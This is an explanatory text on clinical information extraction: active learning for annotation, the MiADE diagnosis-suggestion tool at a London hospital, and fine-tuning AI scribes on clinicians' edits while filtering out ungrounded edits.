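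The savings from active learning depend on whether one counts sentences, words or concepts. In *The Benefits of Word Embeddings Features for Active Learning in Clinical Information Extraction*, Kholghi, De Vine and colleagues (2016) simulated active learning on the i2b2/VA data set, a collection of hospital notes from a 2010 research competition. When sentences were chosen by least confidence, a basic model needed only 24% of them to match a model trained on all of them. When they were chosen at random, it needed 90%. But that 24% contained 43% of the words and 55% of the medical concepts, so someone who has to highlight every concept would save much less work than the sentence count suggests. A rule that also used SNOMED CT to judge which sentences were informative needed 22% of the sentences, which contained 37% of the concepts.

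### Spreading the choice with CAUSE

In *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, Chen, Lask and colleagues (2017) tested active learning with real users. Their program, Active LEARNER, shows one sentence at a time, and the user highlights the medical problems, treatments and lab tests in it. The CRF model retrains in the background once the user has labelled at least five new sentences and the previous round of training has finished. Meanwhile, the user continues through the old ranking of sentences without waiting.

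This arrangement exposes a weakness of least confidence. Similar sentences tend to have similar uncertainties, so the top five might all be prescriptions, and the user would label all five before the model had learned from the first. Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm called CAUSE (Clustering And Uncertainty Sampling Engine) to spread the choice:

1. Before labelling begins, the software groups similar sentences into clusters. A topic model, which finds words that tend to occur in the same documents, describes each sentence as a mixture of topics, and a clustering algorithm groups sentences with similar mixtures.
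2. It gives each cluster a score, the average uncertainty of its sentences: U(C) = sum of u(x) for the sentences in C / number of sentences in C.
3. It takes the clusters with the highest scores, five in this study, and picks the most uncertain sentence from each.

For example, suppose the clinician will label two sentences. One cluster holds prescriptions with uncertainties of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and another holds examination findings with 0.80 and 0.60. Least confidence alone would pick two prescriptions. CAUSE scores the clusters at 0.88 and 0.70 and picks the most uncertain sentence from each, those with 0.90 and 0.80. It picks only one prescription because labelling it may teach the model to recognise the others, which share words such as "mg" around the drug's name. The first sentences have to be chosen at random, because there is no model yet from which to calculate uncertainties.

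Chen and colleagues first compared the methods in a simulation on the i2b2/VA notes. They stopped at about 7,200 words, assuming a user would annotate one word per second for two hours. At that point, the average F1 was 0.713 for CAUSE, 0.697 for least confidence alone and 0.696 for random choice. They also measured the area under each learning curve, which is larger when a method improves the model early. CAUSE scored 0.839, random choice 0.812 and least confidence 0.782. With annotation effort measured in words, least confidence, the traditional form of active learning, therefore did worse over the session than random choice.

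### Two nurses, two hours

Two nurses then used Active LEARNER for two hours with each method, in half-hour sessions in a quiet room. Both had some experience reviewing charts, and the researchers had trained them on the labelling guidelines. The software chose from a pool of 16,338 sentences, and the researchers tested the resulting models on another 4,085.

| | Nurse 1, random | Nurse 1, CAUSE | Nurse 2, random | Nurse 2, CAUSE |
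|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 655 | 232 | 651 | 240 |
| Words per sentence | 12 | 27 | 11 | 27 |
| Words per minute | 68 | 53 | 62 | 54 |
| Concepts labelled | 945 | 926 | 882 | 948 |
| Final F1 of the model | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

CAUSE produced a slightly worse model for one nurse and a slightly better one for the other. Each nurse tried each method only once, so either difference could be due to chance. When Clancy and colleagues repeated random selection 100 times in simulation, the results varied widely.

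The advantage disappeared because the chosen sentences took longer to label. They were more than twice as long as the random ones and contained about four concepts each instead of 1.4. Between 34% and 37% of their words belonged to a concept, compared with 24% to 27% in the random ones, and the nurses worked through them more slowly. The simulation had given each method the same 7,200 words, but in practice nurse 1 covered 8,023 words with random choice and 6,333 with CAUSE.

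As the table shows, the nurses labelled between 7.4 and 7.9 concepts a minute, or roughly 900 in two hours, whichever method was used to choose the sentences. Each nurse's better model came from the test in which that nurse labelled more concepts. Two nurses are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that the amount of labelling mattered at least as much as the method of selection.

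Both nurses labeled randomly selected sentences in the first week and sentences selected by CAUSE in the second. Any benefit from practice would have favored CAUSE, so its failure to outperform random selection is more convincing, but nurse 2's small improvement is weaker evidence for it. The difficult sentences do not seem to have caused more mistakes, since the nurses' labels matched the gold standard about equally well in all four tests (F1 of 0.81 to 0.83).

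Five years earlier, outside medicine, Clancy and colleagues had similarly found that the savings from active learning vanished once they counted human labelling time, and they left it out of MITRE's annotation software. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) also warns that active learning tends to select difficult and ambiguous examples, and recommends actual labelling time as probably the best measure of cost.

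### Adding time to the selection rule

If long sentences take too much time to label for what they add, the software can factor in labeling time when it chooses sentences. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Cost-aware active learning for named entity recognition in clinical text* with an algorithm called Cost-CAUSE, which uses a sentence's words and grammar to predict how long it will take to label, then combines that prediction with the CAUSE ranking.

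The simplest rule of this kind divides uncertainty by predicted time:

value(x) = u(x) / t(x)

The 27-word sentence from the earlier calculation has an uncertainty of 0.75 and takes about 30 seconds at the nurses' speed, so its value is 0.025 per second. The 11-word sentence has an uncertainty of 0.43 and takes about 10 seconds, so its value is 0.043 per second. The new rule therefore selects the short sentence, while least confidence would select the long one. Developers can also raise u or t to a power to give it more influence.

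The rule depends on predicting labelling time reasonably well. *Clinical text annotation*, a related study, timed nine users as they labelled clinical sentences. A linear regression explained about 61% of the variation in time (R² = 0.611). The relevant factors included the user and the order of the sentences as well as the text, so a prediction from the text alone will miss some of the variation. It may still be good enough to avoid showing clinicians the sentences that are least useful for the time they take.

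In simulation, Cost-CAUSE raised the area under the learning curve by up to 5.6% compared with random choice. With real users, it cut labelling time by 20.5% to 30.2%. This is the best evidence that active learning can save clinical annotators time, and it reverses the result of the nurses' test. An earlier version appeared in Chen's 2015 doctoral dissertation, *Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text*, which estimated from simulation that a cost-aware rule would save about 33.3% of the time needed to reach an F1 of 0.70. Real users in that work saved at most about 26.5%.

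Clancy and colleagues thought cost-aware active learning was unlikely to work because they found labelling times so hard to predict, but later results count against this view. Their doubts about simulation are better supported. Wei and colleagues themselves describe real use as "far more complex" and say that users' accuracy, tiredness, and physical and mental condition can influence the outcome.

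### When the labeller is a physician

Physicians' time costs more than annotators' time, so saving 20% to 30% of it is worth more. The saving still has to outweigh the work of setting up the system. Cutting a two-hour session by a quarter saves only half an hour, less than a developer would spend on setup, but cutting a 200-hour project by a quarter saves 50 hours of physicians' time.

Specialists in language technology still find this calculation difficult. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 of them, of whom 63 had used active learning. Respondents described 33 projects since 2020 in which people did the labelling. They rated 91% of the projects as successful, but active learning as effective in only 67%. Reasons for disappointment included unsuitable tools and the effort of setup. Uncertainty about whether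 the method would reduce costs had also been a barrier in a similar survey in 2009. These answers may be too favourable, because the researchers recruited partly by emailing people who had published on active learning.

Because physicians cost more, a hospital can have a nurse or a trained annotator mark "metformin" as a treatment and keep its physicians for questions of judgement, such as what belongs on a problem list. Active LEARNER did not separate these tasks, since its users only had to find concepts. The higher cost does not change the order in which one physician should see the sentences, because multiplying every predicted time by the same hourly rate leaves the ranking unchanged.

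Corrections made during patient care take little extra time, because the physician has usually read the note already. If the software instead picks a sentence from a pool, the sentence probably concerns a patient the physician has never met, and someone has to read it from scratch. The sentence may also make no sense without the rest of the note. A physician shown only "Diabetes, stroke." from the invented record couldn't tell that the diabetes was the mother's.

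Showing the whole note would solve that problem but lose much of the benefit of choosing. In a simulation by Clancy and colleagues, selecting entire documents by uncertainty did no better per word than picking them at random. A hospital could instead ask about one or two uncertain facts in the record the physician already has open. This would take little extra reading, but the choice of questions would depend on which patients were there that day. MedCATtrainer, the labelling tool for the MedCAT program behind MiADE, also offers active learning. A hospital can use the same uncertainty scores to decide which extracted facts to send to a reviewer.

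The hospital needs a separate random sample of sentences for testing, however it chooses the ones for training. Testing on sentences selected for their difficulty would make the software look worse than it is on ordinary notes. Some of the specialists in Romberg and colleagues' survey also complained that the selected sentences reflect the weaknesses of the model that selected them, a problem that matters to a hospital that expects to replace its model in a year or two.

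### Starting from a machine's draft

Another way to save time is to have software label the text first and ask the clinician to correct it. Results before LLMs were mixed. *Learning for Biomedical Information Extraction* (2016), a review, describes a dictionary that marked clinical terms in advance and reduced reviewing time by 13.85% to 21.5%. In another experiment, on removing patients' identifying details from notes, machine assistance did not save a statistically significant amount of time. RapTAT cut labelling time by up to 50% on 401 clinical notes and improved agreement between annotators. The Pittsburgh radiology tool saved about 9%, which is towards the lower end of this range.

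The variation is understandable, because a draft reduces the marking but leaves most of the reading to do. Adults can read ordinary prose at 200 words a minute or more, while the nurses using Active LEARNER worked through 53 to 68. They therefore probably spent most of their two hours deciding what counted as a concept and highlighting it, and a good draft could save much of that time. The Pittsburgh physicians had to search long reports for a few incidental findings, so highlights could save them less time.

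An LLM can draft labels without needing any labelled sentences first, which removes the slow start that active learning was partly designed to shorten. The time needed to correct the draft labels depends on their errors. Clancy and colleagues found that the number of edits predicted labelling time fairly well. About one in four of the findings that GPT-5.2 extracted from neurology notes counted as wrong, but Hier and colleagues thought many of these were probably valid. A reviewer might spend longer deciding whether such a finding is valid than highlighting an obvious one.

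Combining drafts with active learning may save less time than the sum of what each saves alone. Active learning picks the sentences that are hardest for the model, and if the same model writes the drafts, its drafts for those sentences are the most likely to need correcting. Clancy and colleagues suspected that drafts accounted for much of the time saved by tools that combined the two methods. To separate the effects, a hospital would have to time its clinicians on both random and actively selected sentences, with and without drafts. It would also have to check the accuracy of the finished labels, since a draft can save time simply because an inexperienced reviewer accepts its mistakes.

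## MiADE: clinicians check extracted diagnoses at a London hospital

In February 2024, clinicians at University College London Hospitals began checking suggestions from MiADE (Medical information AI Data Extractor) in their own patients' records. Accepting a wrong suggestion adds a false diagnosis to a patient's record, whereas annotators' mistakes in the active learning studies could only spoil a data set. The hospital's researchers had built MiADE to fill the gaps in its problem lists, and they also wanted it to improve with use. According to the project's page, NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Medical information AI Data Extractor (MiADE)*, it would "continuously learn and improve as more text is analysed and checked by clinicians".

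### From a note to a list of suggestions

The hospital's EHR is Epic, a commercial system. To record a coded diagnosis, a clinician normally searches SNOMED CT by keyword and picks an entry. With MiADE, the clinician presses a button while saving a note, Epic sends the text to a server inside the hospital, and suggested codes appear beside the note. Processing takes about three seconds.

Suppose the doctor in the invented example had typed "chest infection" under the heading "Diagnoses", and the line about the patient's mother further down as ordinary prose. MiADE would process the note in these steps:

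1. It divides the note into paragraphs and looks for headings such as "Problem list". Clinicians often write short lists under such headings, and lists are much easier to interpret than prose.
2. MedCAT, the program that finds and codes the conditions, corrects misspelt words (but never abbreviations) and looks for names in its dictionary. It starts with a single word and adds the next one for as long as the words could begin a longer name, which takes it from "chest" to "chest infection".
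3. If a name has several meanings, MedCAT uses the surrounding words to choose between them.
4. The context networks label each condition's status, such as negated or historic.
5. Rules convert some of the results. For example, a negated fever becomes the code for "apyrexia", the absence of fever. The software drops other negated or suspected conditions if no such code exists, along with duplicates and anything on the filter list.
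6. Epic shows which of the remaining codes are already in the record, and the clinician decides which of the others to add.

When MiADE went live, it could also return one concept from outside the headed paragraphs, so it might have suggested the mother's diabetes if the context networks had misclassified the line. Since April 2024 it has ignored text without a relevant heading. This prevents that error, but it also means MiADE will not suggest asthma if the doctor records the patient's asthma only in a sentence without such a heading.

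### How MedCATtrainer uses an annotator's corrections

The third step depends on training. "HR", for example, can mean "heart rate" or "hour". MedCAT stores a vector for each concept, a list of numbers that summarises the words usually found near it. It calculates another vector from the words around "HR" in the new note, and links "HR" to a concept if the two vectors are similar enough. MedCAT can learn most of these vectors without human help, because nearly every concept has at least one unambiguous name, and it can learn from the words around that name.

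People then correct what MedCAT has learned. They use MedCATtrainer, a web page that shows a document with MedCAT's findings marked. *MedCATTrainer* (Searle, Kraljevic and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, in which the annotator clicks a tick or a cross for each finding. The annotator can also add concepts the program missed, as well as new synonyms, abbreviations and misspellings. After clicking a cross, the annotator can run the program again to see whether it now gives the right answer.

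Kraljevic, Searle and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT*, give the rule for updating a concept once an annotator has identified it:

new V = V + (1/n) × (1 − s) × C

Here V is the concept's vector, C is the vector for the words around this mention, n is the number of times the concept has appeared in training, and s is the similarity of the two vectors, from 0 to 1. If a concept has appeared 4 times and the new context is unfamiliar (s = 0.2), MedCAT adds 0.2 × C to the concept's vector (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). If the context is familiar (s = 0.9), it adds 0.025 × C. After 1,000 appearances, the unfamiliar context adds 0.0008 × C. As in IDEAL-X, a single correction has less effect as the counts grow.

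MedCATtrainer can apply these updates after every document or collect the labels for later use. The three informaticians used it to label the 400 discharge summaries for MiADE. The 50 summaries kept for testing contained 551 symptoms and diagnoses, so the 400 probably contained more than 4,000. The developers trained the context networks on the same summaries, but these had few examples of suspected, historic and irrelevant conditions, so they added artificial examples built from common phrases.

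Kraljevic and colleagues measured how much such labels help. At King's College Hospital, also in London, they tested MedCAT on 14 groups of common conditions. The average F1 was 0.638 with the dictionary alone, 0.889 after the program had trained on millions of unlabelled notes, and 0.947 after it had also trained on clinicians' labels. The labels helped, but most of the improvement came from the unlabelled notes. They then moved the King's model to University College London Hospitals, where it scored 0.903. Further training there, including on 499 labelled examples, raised this to 0.926.

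### Accuracy before launch

MiADE has to recognise far more than 14 groups of conditions, and it scored lower. Jiang-Kells and colleagues switched off its heading detection and tested it on the 50 summaries to see how well it could interpret prose.

| Test, diagnoses only | Right | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and coding | 144 | 29 | 25 | 83.2% | 85.2% | 0.84 |
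| Full pipeline, including context | 79 | 43 | 26 | 64.8% | 75.2% | 0.70 |

Suggesting a disease that the doctor had ruled out counted as an error only in the second test. The full pipeline missed a quarter of the diagnoses it should have suggested. Most errors in finding diagnoses that were present came from misspellings and phrases that matched no SNOMED CT synonym.

Neither row shows how accurate MiADE was in use. MiADE is probably more accurate on headed lists than on prose, but Jiang-Kells and colleagues give no figure for lists. They tested only discharge summaries, whereas most suggestions in the live study came from outpatient clinics. The sample was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the full pipeline's precision is wide, from 55.9% to 72.7%.

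### The safety case

English hospitals that introduce clinical software follow national standards that call for a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. The MiADE team held workshops in which clinicians, informaticians and software engineers listed hazards of three kinds: MiADE might crash or leak data, connecting it to Epic might expose faults in a part of Epic the hospital had not used before, and clinicians might fail to vet the suggestions properly. The hospital's Clinical Safety Committee received the safety case, and the hospital then approved a study with up to 100 users. The study covered only diagnoses because the team could not get the drug and allergy functions to work properly with Epic.

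The study protocol, *Feasibility study of ‘MiADE’ point of care natural language processing* (Shah, 2024), rates an inaccurate suggestion as "possible" but gives "minimal risk" of a wrong entry, because a clinician must actively review each suggestion before adding it. The main protection against wrong suggestions was therefore careful review, but the workshops had already identified careless review as a hazard. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a well-known reason why clinicians could miss errors.

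The design offers some protection because nothing enters the record unless someone clicks on it. A clinician who is too busy to look therefore leaves the record unchanged. The remaining danger is that someone clicks without reading, which the team addressed with instructions and training. UCL's *Clinician Information Leaflet* (2023) told users to verify every entry, and the protocol limited access to clinicians who had completed the training. According to *Clinical evaluation of MiADE*, which reports the live study, many clinicians did not recall doing the training. Several wanted more of the coding to be automatic, and only one described checking the suggestions as an important way to keep wrong entries out.

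Shah also argued that MiADE was low-risk because it only suggests structured data for information already in the note. This underrates the effect of adding a code, because a diabetes code on the problem list can trigger reminders that the word "diabetes" in a note cannot.

The study recorded no safety incidents related to MiADE. That is mildly reassuring, but clinicians accepted only about 500 suggestions, and nobody compared the accepted codes with the notes. A false diagnosis can also stay on a problem list unnoticed for years.

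### Who used it

Eighty-five clinicians enrolled, most of them resident doctors or consultants. Participants had access to MiADE for a median of 270 days, but only 24 ever used it to get suggestions. An average of 5.6 people used it each week for the first five weeks and 1.4 after that. Some participants did not know they had access.

In a survey before the launch, over 85% of clinicians rated the structured recording of problems, drugs and allergies as important or very important, but only 18 of 39 said they always or usually used problem lists in outpatient clinics. Many distrusted the lists as inaccurate and incomplete and relied on free text instead, which left the lists incomplete. Some also doubted that updating the lists was part of their job.

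Clinicians said that MiADE suggested wrong diagnoses and missed relevant ones, and that the wrong suggestions in particular could put people off. Still, half of the 12 who answered the later survey found it very or moderately useful. It appealed most to those who had rarely entered codes before. Some specialists who normally coded only the conditions in their own field said it prompted them to add others.

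### The filter and the acceptance rate

A month after the launch, eight clinicians attended a focus group. At the time, MiADE returned symptoms and other findings as well as diagnoses. The clinicians preferred fewer irrelevant suggestions, so on 15 April 2024 the team restricted MiADE to diagnoses under a relevant heading.

Clinicians accepted 22.6% of suggestions (192 of 850) before the change and 73.6% (309 of 420) afterwards. For outpatients alone, the acceptance rate rose from 21.6% to 77.0%. This was an improvement for the people using MiADE, who had far fewer unwanted suggestions to read.

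A higher acceptance rate does not mean that MiADE found more of the patients' diagnoses. Suppose a set of notes contains 50 diagnoses that belong on problem lists. With a loose filter, the software makes 100 suggestions, and clinicians accept only the 30 that are right (30%). With a strict filter, it makes 25 suggestions, and they accept only the 20 that are right (80%).

| Filter | Suggestions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Recall |
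|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100 | 30 | 30/100 = 30% | 30/50 = 60% |
| Strict | 25 | 20 | 20/25 = 80% | 20/50 = 40% |

The acceptance rate has more than doubled, but the software now misses 30 diagnoses instead of 20. The missed diagnoses never appear on the screen, so no one can accept or reject them. A stricter filter can lower recall but not raise it, because it cannot find a diagnosis that the looser one missed.

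The live study's figures, including its average numbers of weekly users, allow a rough estimate of what the filter removed. Before the change, MiADE made about 28 suggestions per user per week, and the user accepted about 6. Afterwards it made about 7, and the user accepted about 5. Most of the suggestions removed were therefore unwanted, though a few useful ones may have gone too. The estimate is rough because the people still using MiADE in the summer may have seen different patients, or written their notes differently, from those who tried it in March. This change in users could also explain some of the rise in the acceptance rate.

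The acceptance rate also differs from precision. A clinician may ignore "cough" in a patient with pneumonia because it adds nothing, even though the patient does have a cough. A clinician in a hurry may also ignore a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one. The acceptance rates, 22.6% early on and 73.6% later, therefore don't show what share of the suggestions were correct.

### Did clinicians record more diagnoses?

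In the live study, clinicians recorded 23.7% more diagnoses per outpatient encounter after MiADE became available (95% confidence interval 14.4% to 33.7%). The analysis covered 12,309 encounters and adjusted for differences between clinicians and changes over time. Without those adjustments, the average rose from 0.665 to 0.904 diagnoses per encounter, an increase of 36%.

The study had no control group, so something else at the hospital might have caused the rise. The best available comparison is between the 14 outpatient clinicians who used MiADE and the 26 who had access but did not use it.

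| | Users, before | Users, after | Non-users, before | Non-users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses per encounter | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Encounters with at least one diagnosis | 49.6% | 54.0% | 41.0% | 40.1% |
| Diagnoses entered through MiADE | 0 | 429 | 0 | 0 |

Diagnoses per encounter rose by about 28% among users and 35% among non-users, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.659). With so few clinicians, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, but if the tool had caused most of the rise, diagnoses should have increased at least as much among users as among non-users.

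After the launch, the 40 clinicians recorded about 1,990 more diagnoses than they would have at the old rate. Even if nobody would have typed any of the 429 diagnoses entered through MiADE by hand, the tool directly accounts for only about a fifth of that increase. Without those 429, the rate would still have risen from 0.81 to 0.91 diagnoses per encounter.

The second row of the table is more favourable to MiADE. The share of encounters with at least one diagnosis rose among users and hardly changed among non-users, as one would expect if the tool led some clinicians to code when they otherwise would not have. But users had chosen the tool and already recorded more than non-users, so they may also have been readier to change their habits.

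Taking part in the study might have affected both groups. The training covered the importance of accurate problem lists as well as how to use MiADE, and people often change their behaviour when they know researchers are watching. To account for this, Shah's protocol included a plan to compare recording before and after clinicians joined the study. The published comparison instead uses one "before" period, from 1 November 2023 to 25 February 2024, although recruitment opened on 27 December. A better test would have been to give all the clinicians the same training and a random half of them MiADE.

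On the wards, recording did not improve. The share of diagnosis codes assigned for billing that had a matching entry on the patient's problem list fell from 8.9% (113 of 1,263) before the launch to 5.1% (170 of 3,336) afterwards. MiADE probably did not cause the fall, since few doctors on each team had enrolled and some teams hardly used problem lists. Most of the inpatient users were resident doctors, who move to another post every four to six months.

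### Why a faster tool seemed slower

Before the launch, Jiang-Kells and colleagues had timed five doctors as they entered lists of ten problems from simulated notes. The doctors averaged 132.3 seconds with Epic's usual search and 14.4 seconds with MiADE, or 89% less. In the live study, clinicians said that MiADE added time to their documentation and was sometimes slow or got stuck.

Part of the difference is that the simulated notes gave each problem its exact SNOMED CT name, so MiADE could find them all and the doctors had little to correct. Jiang-Kells and colleagues intended the test to show the maximum possible saving.

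The simulation also differed in that it compared two ways of coding ten problems, whereas many clinicians at the hospital did not normally code any. For them, the alternative to MiADE was simply to save the note, so even a quick look at the suggestions was extra work. Those who did code regularly could have saved the most time, but they tended to prefer their existing method. The extra time was the clinicians' impression, and measuring it might show that it was small, but they could ignore MiADE if it did not seem worth the time.

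### Which feedback changed the software

The clinicians' feedback did change MiADE through the focus group, where eight people discussed what annoyed them, and the team altered a filter in response. The change was quick, required no retraining, and addressed a complaint that would have been hard to infer from clicks. If clinicians keep ignoring "cough", a developer cannot tell whether MedCAT has misread the notes or has correctly extracted something that nobody wants on a problem list. Clinicians in a meeting can explain why they ignore it. They are less useful for finding missed diagnoses, because they would have to remember what the software had failed to suggest.

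MiADE did not learn from the clinicians' clicks, although Shah had expected in the protocol that "immediate user feedback" would help the system to learn more quickly. Epic discarded the suggestions when the clinician saved the note, so that they would not become part of the legal record, and MiADE did not keep the text it had analysed. The audit logs recorded only whether a clinician had accepted a suggestion. If a clinician rejected "diabetes" because it referred to the patient's mother, the developers did not have the sentence and could not use it to retrain a context network. For the same reason, they could not measure MiADE's accuracy during the study.

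Not keeping patients' text helps protect their privacy. To learn from clinicians' clicks, the hospital would have to store at least the sentence, the suggested code, the clinician's decision and the software version, and control access to them. Even with these records, the developers could not assume that every accepted suggestion was correct.

The study would have produced little training data in any case. Clinicians responded to or ignored 1,270 suggestions in a year, while the informaticians had probably labelled more than 4,000 symptoms and diagnoses in the 400 discharge summaries. The informaticians also marked what MedCAT had missed, which the clinicians' screen did not prompt them to do.

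The hospital had another way to train MedCAT on corrections. Noor, Roguski and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of a Free-Text Analytics Platform*, report that it occasionally fine-tuned its general MedCAT model when clinicians submitted labels through MedCATtrainer. They also describe a tool, then in development, that would let billing coders accept or reject suggested codes, providing feedback to improve the software. Because coders read records to code them, they may be more likely than a doctor in a busy clinic to consider each suggestion. The researchers plan to test future versions of MiADE on new sets of labelled, de-identified notes.

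## Training a language model on clinicians' edits to its drafts

Companies that sell AI scribes have far more feedback to learn from than MiADE's developers did. An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and uses an LLM to draft the note, which the clinician edits and signs. If the hospital keeps both versions, every visit produces a draft and a corrected copy.

An AI scribe writes prose, but it still has to select facts and attach the right dose, date and person to each one, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as a system that extracts codes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and heard of a draft that gave a patient the transplant history of the patient's spouse. This is the same mistake as the mother's diabetes in the invented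 record. The clinician's edits are also corrections, since deleting a sentence rejects it and leaving it alone accepts it.

*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on the edited notes, the obvious way to use these corrections, can teach it to make things up. Five of the six authors are affiliated with Abridge, an American company that sells an AI scribe, and the sixth acknowledges its financial support. Abridge would benefit if edits could be made into good training data, although the paper's main finding is that using them unaltered is risky.

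### Learning from every edit

An earlier Abridge project, *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023), used real edits that doctors and scribes had made as part of their normal work. It collected 215 notes from ten physicians whose conversations the company's software had summarised. One draft read "chest pain", although the patient had answered "Not really. No." when asked about it, and the user changed it to "Denies chest pain." Another read "Fish oil." and the user added the dose, which the doctor had said aloud.

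Ordinary fine-tuning would use only the edited version. Yao and colleagues' method, called SALT, also learns from what the user removed. An algorithm lines up the two versions word by word. In their example, "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", so the user has kept "patient" and "aspirin", deleted "takes", "one" and "daily", and added the rest. Training then makes the kept and added words more likely and the deleted words less likely. In essence, it tries to reduce a penalty, or loss, for each word:

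kept or added word: loss = −log p

deleted word: loss = −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model gives the word at that point. If the model gives the deleted word "daily" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61. Once training has lowered the probability to 0.1, the loss is 0.11.

Yao and colleagues trained a small model on 70 of the notes and compared its summaries of other visits with the edited versions. The F1 for medical concepts was 0.610 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.621 with SALT, a difference within the margin of error. Both kinds of training made the model worse at its original task, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in some of the original training data almost eliminated the forgetting and also raised the F1 on the edited notes to 0.634.

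All these scores measure how closely a summary resembles what the physician signed. A model that guessed a dose the physician happened to add would score well, even if nobody had mentioned the dose during the visit. Yao and colleagues warned that they could not tell whether a user was fixing an error or following a personal preference, and said developers should separate the two, but Jeong and colleagues object that the method still treats every edit as suitable for training.

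### Edits that add what the model could not know

Clinicians know things that are not in the recording. A patient may point to the sore place without naming it. Some of the Irvine clinicians had learned to say what they saw aloud, as in "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm", so that the scribe would include it. When clinicians don't say such a fact aloud, they have to type it into the draft.

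Jeong and colleagues call an edit ungrounded when it changes the clinical content in a way the model's input does not support. Such an edit is a bad training example, even though it is often true and may be important for the patient.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 100 edited summaries of patients with pneumonia. In 80 of them, the doctor has added "Blood cultures were negative", a result that was not in the model's input. Fine-tuning trains the model to assign a higher probability to the edited text. Nothing in the input distinguishes these 80 patients from the other 20, so the model fits the edits best by giving the sentence a probability of about 80% for every patient. If it then writes whatever is most probable, it will report negative cultures for all 100 patients, including any whose cultures grew bacteria.

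Jeong and colleagues estimated how common these edits are using notes from 30,000 encounters in which American clinicians used an AI scribe between 2023 and 2026. They examined only the "assessment and plan", the section where the clinician gives a diagnosis and the next steps. An LLM flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One of the researchers reviewed 20 random encounters and judged 80% of the flags correct, which gives an estimate that 45.6% of notes (0.57 × 0.80) contain such an edit.

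The paper's figure of "over 45%" therefore depends on a sample of 20. With a sample that small, the share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52% of all notes. Even the low end would be too high to ignore. The calculation also leaves out any ungrounded edits the LLM missed, so the true figure may be higher.

### Splitting, tagging and undoing the edits

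Jeong and colleagues train on only some of a clinician's edits. They first divide the changes between the draft and the final note into "atomic" edits, each the smallest change made for a single reason. A physician who corrects a drug's name and turns the paragraph into bullet points has made two edits. They then classify each edit in three ways.

Clinical edits change the clinical content of a draft, such as replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin". They include fixing an error, adding something the draft left out, cutting unnecessary detail, being more specific, and sounding more or less certain. Non-clinical edits, such as changing "year old" to "y.o.", leave the clinical content unchanged.

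Only clinical edits are classified as *grounded* or *ungrounded*. The change to "vancomycin" is grounded if one of the notes given to the model names the drug, and ungrounded if only the physician knew which antibiotic the patient had received.

Edits can be general ("global" in the paper) or personal. Most clinicians would correct a draft that sent the patient to the cardiac intensive care unit instead of the surgical one, so that edit is general. An edit that reflects a preference for bullet points is personal. Personal edits are usually non-clinical, but some clinicians also like to include more background or express more doubt than others.

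GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, does the splitting and tagging. It receives the draft, the edited version and all the earlier notes, and returns a list of edits with the exact wording before and after each one. A filter then undoes the unwanted edits in the training copy by removing additions, restoring deletions and putting back the draft's wording where the clinician had replaced it. GPT-5.5 also repairs any sentences that this breaks, though skipping the repairs made little difference to the results.

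Suppose the draft reads "She received antibiotics for pneumonia," and the physician changes it to "She received vancomycin for pneumonia. Blood cultures were negative." If the earlier notes include the vancomycin but not the cultures, the filter keeps the first sentence of the correction and removes the second. The model can then learn to name the drug without learning to invent a test result. The patient's record still contains both facts, because the filter changes only the copy used for training.

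### Testing the method on simulated edits

Real drafts and their edits are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified hospital records that researchers can apply to use. They selected 5,821 admissions and gave each patient's earlier notes to three small open models: Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The models wrote the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that covers the main events, diagnoses and treatments.

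The database contained a clinician-written version for each admission. GPT-5.5 used it to simulate the edits, first changing the draft's facts to match the clinician's version and then changing the draft's style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 simulated edits and found all of them reasonable. The tagger labeled about 28% of the edits to Llama's drafts as ungrounded.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on edited versions of its own drafts, with either all the edits kept or some undone. They measured agreement with clinicians' summaries using MEDCON, which compares the medical terms in two texts and gives a score from 0 to 1. For this comparison they used summaries from 100 admissions, without the claims that the notes did not support. Clinicians had already checked the summaries' claims for VeriFact, a project on verifying such text against the record. To measure factual accuracy,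 the researchers estimated the share of each summary's claims that the earlier notes support and scored each summary from 1 to 5.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Agreement (MEDCON) | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Nothing | 0.229 | 86% | 2.32 |
| Gemma | All edits | 0.359 | 80% | 2.14 |
| Gemma | Ungrounded edits undone | 0.355 | 88% | 3.16 |
| Qwen | Nothing | 0.253 | 90% | 3.39 |
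| Qwen | All edits | 0.380 | 75% | 1.94 |
| Qwen | Ungrounded edits undone | 0.371 | 88% | 3.32 |

Training on all the edits made Gemma, Qwen and Llama agree more with clinicians but made them less accurate. Llama's agreement rose from 0.290 to 0.363, while its accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. A developer who measured only agreement, as Yao and colleagues mostly did, would have concluded that all three models had improved. Undoing the ungrounded edits kept more than 90% of the gain in agreement for Gemma and Qwen, restored nearly all of Qwen's accuracy, and made Gemma more accurate than it was before training.

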